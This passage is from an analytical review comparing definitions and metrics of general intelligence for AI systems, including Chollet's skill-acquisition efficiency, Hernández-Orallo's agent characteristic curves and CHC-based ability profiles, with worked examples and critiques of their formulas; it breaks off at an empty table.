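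The rat example is convincing about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't show that budgets can be ignored. Unavoidable limits affect which agents can exist, but they don't separate an agent that answers in a minute from one that takes a year, because the environment in Legg and Hutter's framework waits for each agent to act. That difference would matter to a firm deciding whether an assistant can run its office.

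Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which makes these limits central. On this view, a system shows intelligence when it has to act without knowing enough to be sure of the answer or having time to consider every option. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game has enough knowledge and time, so its perfect play doesn't count as intelligence. Wang's system, NARS, draws conclusions from uncertain and incomplete evidence and revises them as new evidence comes in.

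Bennett prefers Wang's definition because it avoids treating intelligence as a property of software alone, and says it also implies the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That doesn't follow from the definition's wording. A spam filter with little memory adapts to its owner's email under tight limits and without enough information to be certain, but it can't do anything else. Breadth follows only if the system's environment can present it with many kinds of problem, and then the breadth comes from the description of the environment. Wang's definition covers adaptation and resource limits well, but it doesn't provide a number, so it isn't enough by itself to determine which of two adaptive systems is more general.

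### How efficiently a system gains skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the complaint that developers can "buy" skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can do well at almost any particular task without being able to cope with a new one. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some technical details, his measure is

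$$\text{average over the tasks in scope of}\quad \frac{\text{value of the skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet distinguishes between an "intelligent system", which practises a task, and the "skill program" it writes, which then has to deal with new situations by itself. This is like an assistant studying last year's invoices and writing a procedure that someone else then tests on this year's invoices without the assistant's help.

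The scope is the range of tasks the tester's claim covers, and corresponds to breadth. Each task also has a value, which reflects how much skill at it matters. Chollet calls the function that assigns these values the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition. For human-like intelligence, he would give high value to tasks that matter to people and none to tasks irrelevant to human experience.

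Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the practice. Suppose every item on last year's invoices carried 20% tax. The shortest program that handles them all adds 20% to everything, but this year's invoices include some items that are exempt. Chollet writes the difficulty as

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{test solution} \mid \text{training solution})}{H(\text{test solution})}$$

where $H$ is again the length of the shortest program. If a program that passes the test needs 100 bits from scratch, but only 30 bits for someone who already has the training program, the difficulty is 0.3. It is zero if the training program already passes the test. Chollet's text describes the ratio as the fraction of the test solution that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained, which is what the rest of his argument requires.

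Generalisation difficulty covers some of what Majumdar calls robustness, because altering the requests is one way to make a test differ from practice. But robustness is about how much performance the system loses, while generalisation difficulty is a property of the task, the practice material and the level of skill required. The system gets credit for robustness when it learns a task with high generalisation difficulty.

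Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts, and experience is what it gets from practice. Suppose two assistants learn the invoice job, which has a difficulty of 0.3 and a value of 1, and produce equally good invoices. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 1. The second needs the same experience but has priors of 0.4, because its developers built in most of the tax code, so it scores only 0.5.

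Majumdar's budget counts experience as one of several resources, but Chollet's definition doesn't limit computing, time or energy, which he discusses separately. Adaptation corresponds to the whole ratio, not to any single term. Chollet's measure also fixes a weakness in Majumdar's axioms. The hundred fixed scripts that met Majumdar's adaptation condition score close to zero on it because they had the skill from the start.

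Chollet's framework handles transfer less well. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in priors, though he says the framework could be extended to lifelong learning. Knowledge from earlier tasks would then presumably count among the priors for later ones. An assistant that learned payroll faster because it already knew expense claims would need less experience but be counted as having more priors, so its score might not improve.

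Breadth also depends on the tester's choice of scope, which the ratio doesn't determine. Because the measure is an average, an assistant that learns three tasks very efficiently can score higher than one that learns three hundred fairly efficiently, if each is judged only on the tasks it can learn. To compare them properly, the tester must use the same scope for both and count the failures.

### Robustness and flexibility as degrees of one thing

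Chollet arranges generalisation, the ability to handle unfamiliar situations, on a scale. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by going through every position. The next is local generalisation, or robustness, which means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs after learning to do so from others. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers couldn't have foreseen. A robot would need this to pass Wozniak's coffee test. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks within human experience. He doesn't think universality, a still wider range, is a reasonable goal.

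If this is a single scale, then robustness and flexibility are lower and higher amounts of the same ability, rather than separate parts of generality. But situations higher on the scale are both less familiar and drawn from more kinds of task. An expert system for plumbing might cope with very strange pipework but be unable to do anything else, while an office assistant might cope with slightly unusual cases of a hundred different jobs. The scale doesn't determine which of them ranks higher. Success higher up also doesn't guarantee success lower down, since an assistant could work out how to do a job that nobody had thought of and still get a familiar request wrong because someone misspelt it.

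Chollet compares his scale to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a psychological model with specific skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and one general factor at the top. The comparison supports the single-quantity view less than it appears to, because the middle layer contains several broad abilities, and a person can be better at one than another. The general factor is also latent, meaning that psychologists inferred it from people's test scores. Researchers need data to establish whether AI systems' scores show the same pattern, because a definition can't settle it.

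Chollet's measure of difficulty uses program lengths, so it also assumes a fixed reference machine. Bennett regards the measure as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's for this reason. Leike and Hutter's proofs are about a different formula, so they don't show that Chollet's can be manipulated to the same extent. But a language with a short instruction for tax exemptions would lower the measured difficulty of the invoice test.

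The same issue arises in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021), which tries to make Chollet's idea computable. Chollet's framework does have a quantitative measure of generalisation difficulty, though the paper says it doesn't, but nobody can compute it. In the paper's version, the "g-index", a system writes programs by connecting ready-made blocks, such as one that queries a web browser or one that saves a file. A program is scored by how closely its structure matches a reference solution, and a task's difficulty is estimated from how far its solution lies from the nearest ones in the training set. The paper reports numerical results for several language models. But a block can hide a process of any complexity, so whoever designs the blocks partly determines which tasks look alike and which look hard, much as the designer of a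 reference machine does.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) would drop the word "general". They argue that even humans aren't general, and that AI should aim for specialised systems that outperform humans. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

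They say this is closest to Chollet's definition, but they object to his calling human-centred ability "general" and to his view that researchers should measure progress specifically against human intelligence. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They also object that it favours ability over adaptability.

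Neither objection to Legg and Hutter is strong. The first relies on the same theorem as Majumdar's objection to "can learn anything". That theorem applies when all problems count equally, but Legg and Hutter give simple environments much more weight. Universal intelligence is also a scale on which even a simple learner gets a score, so using it doesn't require building a system that reaches the top. Agents have to learn each environment from its rewards, so they must adapt to score highly.

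Their case for specialisation is that resources are limited. A system that has to fold proteins and also fold laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist, unless it divides internally into specialists. But the definition of SAI requires a system that can *learn* to outdo people at any task they do, including both of these. In Chollet's terms, the skill program for folding proteins can be as narrow as one likes, but the intelligent system that produces it has to be extremely broad, so SAI still requires generality in the learner.

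Goldfeder and colleagues also complain that nobody can properly assess a definition based on performance, because the list of tasks to test would never end. Measuring how fast a system learns doesn't avoid this problem, since someone must still choose the tasks. Their definition includes tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", but they don't settle what utility means, suggesting economic value and social agreement as possibilities. They consider the choice largely separate from their argument, but it would affect the results, because a system might quickly learn work that companies pay for and be slow to learn work that people value but nobody buys.

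Learning speed can be measured by the time a system takes or by the number of examples it needs. Suppose one system learns a job from ten examples but needs three days of computing, and another needs ten thousand examples but finishes in an hour. A hospital with only ten recorded cases of a rare disease would need the first, and a company with millions of customer emails would probably choose the second.

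## Generality as even success up to a level of difficulty

Goldfeder and colleagues rejected Legg and Hutter's definition partly because no system with finite resources could do well everywhere. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, accept this limit but still use the word "general". They call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low and it can do nothing beyond it. An office assistant that can handle every simple request but no complicated ones is general but not very capable.

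Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect limited resources to favour agents that succeed evenly up to a level of difficulty. Suppose a species could, with the same effort, evolve to cope with either two easy situations or one hard one. If all three are equally common and rewarding, it does better to cope with the two easy ones. But a firm that earns most of its money from one hard job should buy a specialist, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that real tasks differ in how often they occur and how rewarding they are.

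An earlier report by Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, gives a formula for how much memory this coverage takes if an agent stores a ready-made solution to every task. If difficulty is the length of the shortest solution in bits, there are up to $2^h$ solutions of length $h$. Storing all those of up to 10 bits takes about 18,000 bits of memory, and storing all those of up to 20 bits takes about 40 million. The easy levels take by far the least memory to cover. An agent that learns its solutions can be much smaller, but it needs data and time.

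### The agent characteristic curve

Measuring evenness by how much an agent's scores vary from task to task can mislead when the tasks differ in difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example in which two agents each answer 24 questions, in six groups of four, and each gets 15 right. The first agent looks more general because it gets something right in every group, while the second fails two groups completely. But the groups differ in difficulty, and the second agent is consistently good at the easy questions and does worse on the harder ones. The first is inconsistent at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject area wrong.

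They therefore plot success against difficulty, which gives the agent characteristic curve. Let $\psi(h)$ be the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty $h$, from 0 to 1. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

A second integral gives more weight to successes on harder tasks:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Spread and generality are then

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

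An agent that succeeds at every task up to difficulty $\Psi$ and at nothing harder has $M = \Psi^2/2$, the lowest value possible for that capability. Its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. An agent with the same capability has a larger spread if it fails some tasks below $\Psi$ and succeeds at some above it.

Suppose an office rates its jobs from 0 to 10 for difficulty. Assistant A does every job up to 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and none above 6. Assistant B does half the jobs at every level.

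| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability $\Psi$ | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| $M$ | 8 + 5 = 13 | 25 |
| Spread $S$ | √(26 − 25) = 1 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality $\Gamma$ | 1 | 0.2 |

If the office knows A's capability and a job's rating, it can usually predict whether A will manage the job. For B, its predictions would be no better than chance. A highly general agent is therefore one whose results can be nearly summarised by a single number, its capability. This account is closer to the single-quantity view than it first appears, but here generality measures how well that number summarises the agent's results.

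The measure heavily penalizes agents for poor results on easy tasks. In Hernández-Orallo's analysis of the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, each opponent is a task, and the task's difficulty is that opponent's final score. Zappa, the winner, beat every opponent except the last-placed program, with which it drew. It had the highest capability of the twelve programs, at 10.12, but its generality was only 0.28, compared with an average of 0.52.

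Failing the same easy tasks also lowers generality more for a more capable agent. An agent that succeeds at every task up to difficulty 5, except those easier than 0.1, has a generality of about 1. One that succeeds up to difficulty 20 with the same gap has a generality of about 0.5. This is defensible, since it is stranger for a grandmaster to forget how a knight moves than for a beginner to forget it, but it means that capability still affects $\Gamma$ once the curve has a gap.

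### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues convert spread to normalised generality to compare tests with different difficulty scales. Normalised generality is 1 for a perfect step, 0 for a flat curve like B's, and −1 for an agent that succeeds only on the hardest tasks. The formula as printed takes the square root of a negative number for any agent with a spread below that of a flat curve, which includes most of the agents in the study. One could repair it by taking the root of the absolute value and restoring the sign, or by dropping the root. Both repairs give the right endpoints but can differ considerably in between. If an agent's squared spread is four-fifths of the flat-curve value, the first gives 0.45 and the second 0.2. The averages below are therefore more useful for rough comparison than as exact values.

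| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the pattern | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
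| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Chess, 2005 | 12 programs | Opponent's score | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Chess, 2015 | 9 programs | Opponent's score | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 45 Atari games | 23 AI systems, human reference | Comparison with the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| 45 Atari games | 23 AI systems, human reference | Rank to beat | 0.83 | −0.17 |
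| 49 other video games | 23 AI systems | Rank to beat | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Rank to beat | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Reference scores to beat | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The last column bears on Spearman's law of diminishing returns, an old hypothesis in psychology that general intelligence shows more strongly in less able groups. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) asked a similar question about AI, whether the methods that perform best are also the most general. In the 2021 data, more capable agents are rarely less general. The clearest exception is one of the two analyses of iris flowers.

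For individuals, high capability does not always come with high generality. Two programs that continue letter series by looking for arithmetic progressions scored high for capability, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of that type but failed simple series of other types. In the 23-maze test, the correlation between the two measures was almost zero, and 66 of the 496 people did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

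Part of this independence comes from the definitions. If someone shifts a whole curve to the right and fills the gap with successes, capability rises and generality stays the same, so the two need not move together. The letter-series programs are good evidence that they also vary independently in some real agents. The correlation of 0.92 in object recognition is weak evidence that they move together in practice. It comes from eight data points that cover a narrow range of difficulty, and the study pooled 1,472 people into one of those points and five macaques into another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the experimental setting explains the correlation.

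The rat results show the method's value better. Researchers usually score the odour test by how many correct answers a rat gives in a row before its first mistake, on the assumption that a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails. But most of the rats had nearly flat curves. They made mistakes with few odours to remember and still succeeded with many, so they had no such limit for the usual score to measure.

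The high figures near the bottom of the table are less impressive. When difficulty is a rank or a reference score to beat, an agent that passes the hard version of a game has automatically passed every easier version. No agent's curve can rise, so normalised generality can't be negative. The row for the 2015 chess championship may also contain a copying error. Its two figures are identical to those for the letter series, and they don't fit the paper's remark that average generality was higher in 2015 than in 2005.

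### Who decides what is difficult

Testers can make any agent score as fully general by rating the tasks it does as easy and the rest as hard. For example, a chess program has a perfect step curve if difficulty is defined as how much a task differs from chess. The account therefore needs a difficulty function that testers can justify without looking at the agent's results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of this function is now prominent.

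The definition of difficulty can change which classifiers rank highest in capability and generality. Two analyses use the same classifiers' answers on the iris data, where the task is to sort 150 flowers into three species from four measurements. In the first, a flower is difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belong to other species. A neural network then has the highest capability, and a type of decision tree has the highest generality. In the second, a flower is difficult if a decision tree needs many questions to classify it, and the top places go to a linear discriminant and a support vector machine, two other standard methods.

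Even a change of scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose one assistant does half the jobs at every difficulty level from 0 to 10, and another does every job up to 4.5 and nothing harder. Their capabilities are 5 and 4.5. If the office takes the square root of every difficulty rating, the jobs stay in the same order of difficulty, but the capabilities become 1.58 and 2.12.

Hernández-Orallo lists several ways to estimate a task's difficulty: from human performance, the performance of a population of AI systems, features of the task, the resources it takes, or the strength of an opponent. Human performance is the easiest to explain, but it can mislead. A pocket calculator can multiply twelve-digit numbers, which people find hard, but can't read a shopping list, which they find easy. Its failure looks bizarre on a scale of human difficulty, but might look ordinary on a scale based on how much computing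 each task needs.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing the task, including the steps for trying candidates and checking them. The definition needs a threshold for what counts as acceptable, because a translation task that allows three mistakes is easier than one that allows none. It is also hard to rate a single question in isolation. "30 + 0" is easy as an instance of addition, but any single sum is easy for a program that has stored the answer.

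This definition depends on a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's does. Hernández-Orallo argues that it is less sensitive to the choice of machine, because a change of machine adds at most a constant to each difficulty instead of multiplying a weight, and so increases an agent's spread by at most a constant. This holds for an agent whose success drops sharply, but not for uneven agents. If difficulty is again program length, an agent that succeeds on every task whose solution begins with 0 and fails on every task whose solution begins with 1 has a flat curve at one half and a spread of 10 over a range of 20 bits.

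On a machine where programs that begin with 1 need five extra bits, the failures move up five levels. The number of programs doubles with every bit, so successes at those levels outnumber failures by 32 to one. The spread falls to about 3. Over a range of 200 bits, it falls from 100 to about 33, and switching back to the original machine raises it by the same amount. The change therefore grows with the range, and no constant limits it.

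### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar and colleagues used these curves in November 2025 to argue that researchers should evaluate language models for generality instead of intelligence. They think talk of intelligence usually combines three assumptions: that a system should do many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks reliably reveals its ability, and that intelligence is a real property behind its performance. They would keep only the first. They reject the second because fixed sets of tasks lose their value as models master them or learn tricks specific to them, and because the work people want from models changes. They see no practical gain in the third, since overlap between the demands of different tasks could explain why scores rise together.

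As their first piece of evidence, Dhar and colleagues compare several models' results on two benchmarks. ARC-AGI, which grew out of Chollet's paper, consists of grid puzzles in which a system must work out a rule from a few examples. LMArena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two answers to the same request. Dhar and colleagues find that the trends "differ significantly", so a model that scores higher on ARC-AGI doesn't necessarily do better on LMArena. They conclude that intelligence benchmarks are poor guides to what users care about.

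The comparison is weak evidence. The text gives no correlation, and with almost any two measures, the higher scorer on one isn't always higher on the other. Votes may also reflect an answer's tone or length. The comparison also gives no reason to prefer generality to intelligence, because neither benchmark measures generality. Dhar and colleagues also show that models' results vary across school science questions, a text-extraction task and programming questions. If the order of the models changes from one kind of work to the next, that is a problem for any single ranking, including a ranking by generality.

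Dhar and colleagues' main argument is conceptual. They reject any evaluation that depends on the average alone, because two models can have the same average although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They are right, as assistants A and B show. But they have already *defined* generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, so their objection rules out their own definition. They later call the reciprocal of spread "a direct measure of generality" without withdrawing the first definition. One could report both numbers, as the 2021 study does under the names capability and generality. Giving both the same name makes them look like a single idea that has passed every test.

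Dhar and colleagues return to the average in their theorems. They claim that testing a model on $n$ tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating its overall performance by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. In their proof, the error has two sources. One shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of examples per task, and the other as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They then replace the sum with $1/\sqrt{nm}$, which doesn't follow. With 100 tasks and 10,000 examples of each, and ignoring constants, the sum is 0.11 and the replacement is 0.001. A million more examples of the same 100 tasks would not show how the model does on other kinds of task. Testing on more tasks does improve the estimate of the average, but Dhar and colleagues had already found the average inadequate.

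### Two formulas for spread

Dhar and colleagues say that their measure follows the one from 2021, but the formula is different:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the tasks on which the agent succeeds. The formula measures how far apart the successes are, not how many gaps lie below them. If an agent succeeds on everything up to difficulty $h$, its average is $h/2$ and the integral is $h^3/12$. Doubling $h$ multiplies this squared spread by eight, even though the agent still has no gaps.

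| Agent succeeds on | Generality, 2021 formula | Generality, Dhar and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 3 | Infinite | 0.67 |
| Everything up to 6 | Infinite | 0.24 |
| Half the tasks at every level up to 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Only the tasks between 5 and 6 | 0.32 | 3.46 |

Under the newer formula, an agent that does everything up to 6 would become more general by failing half its tasks at random. The agent in the table that scores as most general can do only a narrow band of hard tasks, although Dhar and colleagues say a small spread means success concentrated on the easier tasks. Dividing by capability, which would turn the integral into an ordinary variance, doesn't solve the problem, because the result for a perfect step is still $h^2/12$.

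They could adopt the 2021 formula, since their case for looking at the shape of the curve doesn't depend on their own formula. They also claim that the measure is stable when the distribution of tasks shifts. This holds if a tester draws more hard tasks than before, because the curve records success separately at each level. But if the tester replaces the invoices at level 3 with travel bookings of equal difficulty, an assistant that can only do invoices gets a different curve.

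### What the curve leaves out

The curve covers breadth best of Majumdar's five parts, though generality here means success on all tasks up to a level of difficulty rather than on a large share of all tasks. But the curve doesn't show which kinds of job an assistant fails. Assistant B's flat curve could mean that it fails half of every kind of job at random, or that it does invoices perfectly and can't book travel. An office could fix the second problem by buying another specialist.

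This measure of generality reflects robustness only if the tester includes altered tasks, and the effect of failing one depends on its difficulty rating. If a misspelt request is rated the same as the original, an assistant that fails it has a gap in its curve and loses generality, but if the request is rated as harder, the failure may only mark the limit of the assistant's capability. The object-recognition test rated difficulty by distortion.

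The 2021 results don't measure adaptation, since they cover only what the agents could already do. A set of fixed scripts would count as fully general if it could do every task up to some level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say one could draw a curve for learning tasks, with difficulty depending on how much teaching the agent gets and which skills it needs first, but they leave this to future research. The formulas don't include transfer, because a curve describes one agent at one time.

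Resource limits motivate this account, and difficulty can represent the resources a task requires. But the curve doesn't show how much the agent used, so a fast assistant and a slow one can have the same capability and generality.

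## Generality as a profile of abilities

A profile gives each ability its own score, so it can show whether an assistant that fails half its jobs struggles with arithmetic, reading or remembering last week's instructions. People who favour profiles think that intelligence is a set of abilities and that a total score hides the most useful information.

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, explains why testers would measure abilities instead of performance on particular tasks. They can evaluate a chess program by watching it play, since that is its only task. But a general system has to cope with problems it has never seen, so testers need evidence of what it can do or learn to do.

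### What psychologists count as an ability

In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave students dozens of short tests and looked for groups of tests on which scores rose and fell together. This method, factor analysis, gave him seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. When he tested schoolchildren, he found that these abilities were less separate than he had first thought, since children who were strong in one tended to be strong in the others.

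Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences now has eight dimensions: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic. Gardner chose them using criteria such as whether brain damage can destroy an ability while sparing the rest and whether some children are prodigies in it, rather than deriving them from test scores.

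In *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, Waterhouse (2023) objects that factor studies haven't shown Gardner's eight intelligences to be independent, and that no researcher has looked directly for their basis in the brain. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* defends Gardner by matching more than 500 studies of brain function, most of which used scans, to the skills that make up each intelligence. This is weak support because any skill involves some brain activity, and the same studies might match a list of six or twelve intelligences equally well.

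Robert Sternberg's 1985 theory distinguishes analytical, creative and practical intelligence, which are ways of using one's mind rather than subject areas. Creative intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar situations, and practical intelligence includes adapting to one's surroundings. But when the psychologist Nathan Brody reanalysed Sternberg's test data in 2003, he found that the three abilities were less independent than Sternberg had claimed.

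Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory has the best support of the four. It also comes from factor analysis, but draws on about a century of studies. The narrow abilities in its bottom layer include induction, associative memory (linking a face to a name, for instance) and spatial scanning (finding a path through a maze). The broad abilities above them include fluid reasoning, visual processing and processing speed. Psychologists dispute how much the general factor at the top explains.

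By the 2000s, the designers of almost all the major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards the CHC model. This shows that psychologists trust the model, but it isn't independent evidence for it, because a designer who writes questions to fit a set of categories will tend to find those categories in the answers.

### Ten domains at ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues apply CHC theory to machines. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but also cite published criticism of it. Kevin McGrew, one of the co-authors, helped develop the theory.

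The definition leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch, to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. The remaining ten domains are worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for each domain instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. One reasoning task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. A working-memory task gives the system the list 10, 20, 30 and asks it to add 40 and then reverse the order. To test long-term storage, a grader might ask the system to summarize the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before. Anyone can grade a system, and can use better questions when old ones leak into training data. The disadvantage, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept, is that two graders may give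 the same system different scores.

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
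| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, parts of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Nearly everything except reading, writing and sums |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The total rose by 30 points. Reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning account for 17 of them, and vision and hearing for another 10. Storage, retrieval and speed, three of the ten domains, contributed nothing. The totals alone don't show this, and could lead a reader to expect another such rise to bring the score to 87. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile as well as the total, noting that a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia if all the missing points were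 in long-term storage.

The ten domains count equally, but the tasks within them carry different weights. Recognising speech is worth 4 points, generating images and short videos is worth 3, and working out a rule from feedback is worth 1. Hendrycks and colleagues say other weights could be reasonable.

A profile also loses detail when it has fewer dimensions. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten domains to crystallised ability (roughly, accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid ability (roughly, reasoning on the spot). It counts long-term storage as crystallised ability and leaves out vision and hearing. If we average GPT-5's scores within these groups, we get 66% for crystallised ability and 47% for fluid ability, and can no longer see that the model scored zero for storage.

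These profiles are now out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

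*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested newer models, but only on creative tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 topped its overall ranking, but no model came first in all of the benchmark's domains. This suggests that strong models still had uneven abilities in 2026, though the results don't show how any of them would score on the ten domains.

### From a grid to a set of faculties

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, uses a simpler scheme that classifies a system by how well it performs and whether it is narrow or general.

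| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

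A level below these covers software with no AI, such as a calculator. *AGI Defined* reports that Morris and colleagues rated the large models of the time as "emerging AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) adds that they saw the "competent" level as closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

The grid separates capability from generality, as the difficulty curve does, but it has only two values for generality. A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks, so two systems could both be "competent" even if one can't plan and the other can't read a graph. This requirement is close to Majumdar's breadth condition, with "most" as the tolerance. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks, so adaptation counts as one kind of task among many.

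DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a profile of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks. Shane Legg, who proposed measuring intelligence with a single number with Hutter in 2007, is a co-author.

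Burnell and colleagues propose measuring a system in three steps. Testers first give it many tasks for each faculty, using questions it can't have seen. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The paper illustrates the results with three invented systems and doesn't score any real one.

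One of their patterns is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties, which they say matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. It does match at least half the sample on each faculty, but not necessarily the same people every time. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would fall below the median on all ten, and nearly everyone else would have at least one faculty on which they beat a system just above the median. Human abilities are related, so the share of people below the median on all ten would be larger, though still under half. The problem mostly disappears for a system at the 99th percentile on all ten. At most 1% of people could beat it on each faculty, so at least 90% couldn't beat it on any.

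When the framework came out, testers lacked good enough tests to draw a full profile. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in a blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. They named five faculties where the gap in tests was largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The choice of list affects what counts as a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give understanding other people's beliefs 2 points out of 100, under reasoning, though they also test some social skills elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues place it under social cognition, one of their ten faculties. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses only five domains, one of which covers the senses and movement. A chatbot without a body therefore has a large gap in that profile but loses no points for this on Hendrycks and colleagues'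 list.

### Abilities as rows, behaviour as columns

All of these lists except Sternberg's mainly divide intelligence by content, such as memory, reasoning or vision. Majumdar's composite view divides it by how performance varies across tasks, how it changes with practice or when the tasks are altered, and what resources it requires. One can combine the two divisions, just as a physiotherapist can test both an arm and a leg for strength, flexibility and stamina.

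*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) makes a similar comparison. It rates systems on axes such as autonomy, tool use and self-revision, and matches each axis to the closest CHC domains, though it says several axes go beyond CHC. This matching misleadingly suggests that each kind of behaviour goes with particular abilities, when whether a system improves with practice, for example, can differ between mathematics, reading and recognising faces.

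The table below fills in two rows, using results that Hendrycks and colleagues and Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025.

| Ability | Breadth | Adaptation | Transfer | Robustness | Resource limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
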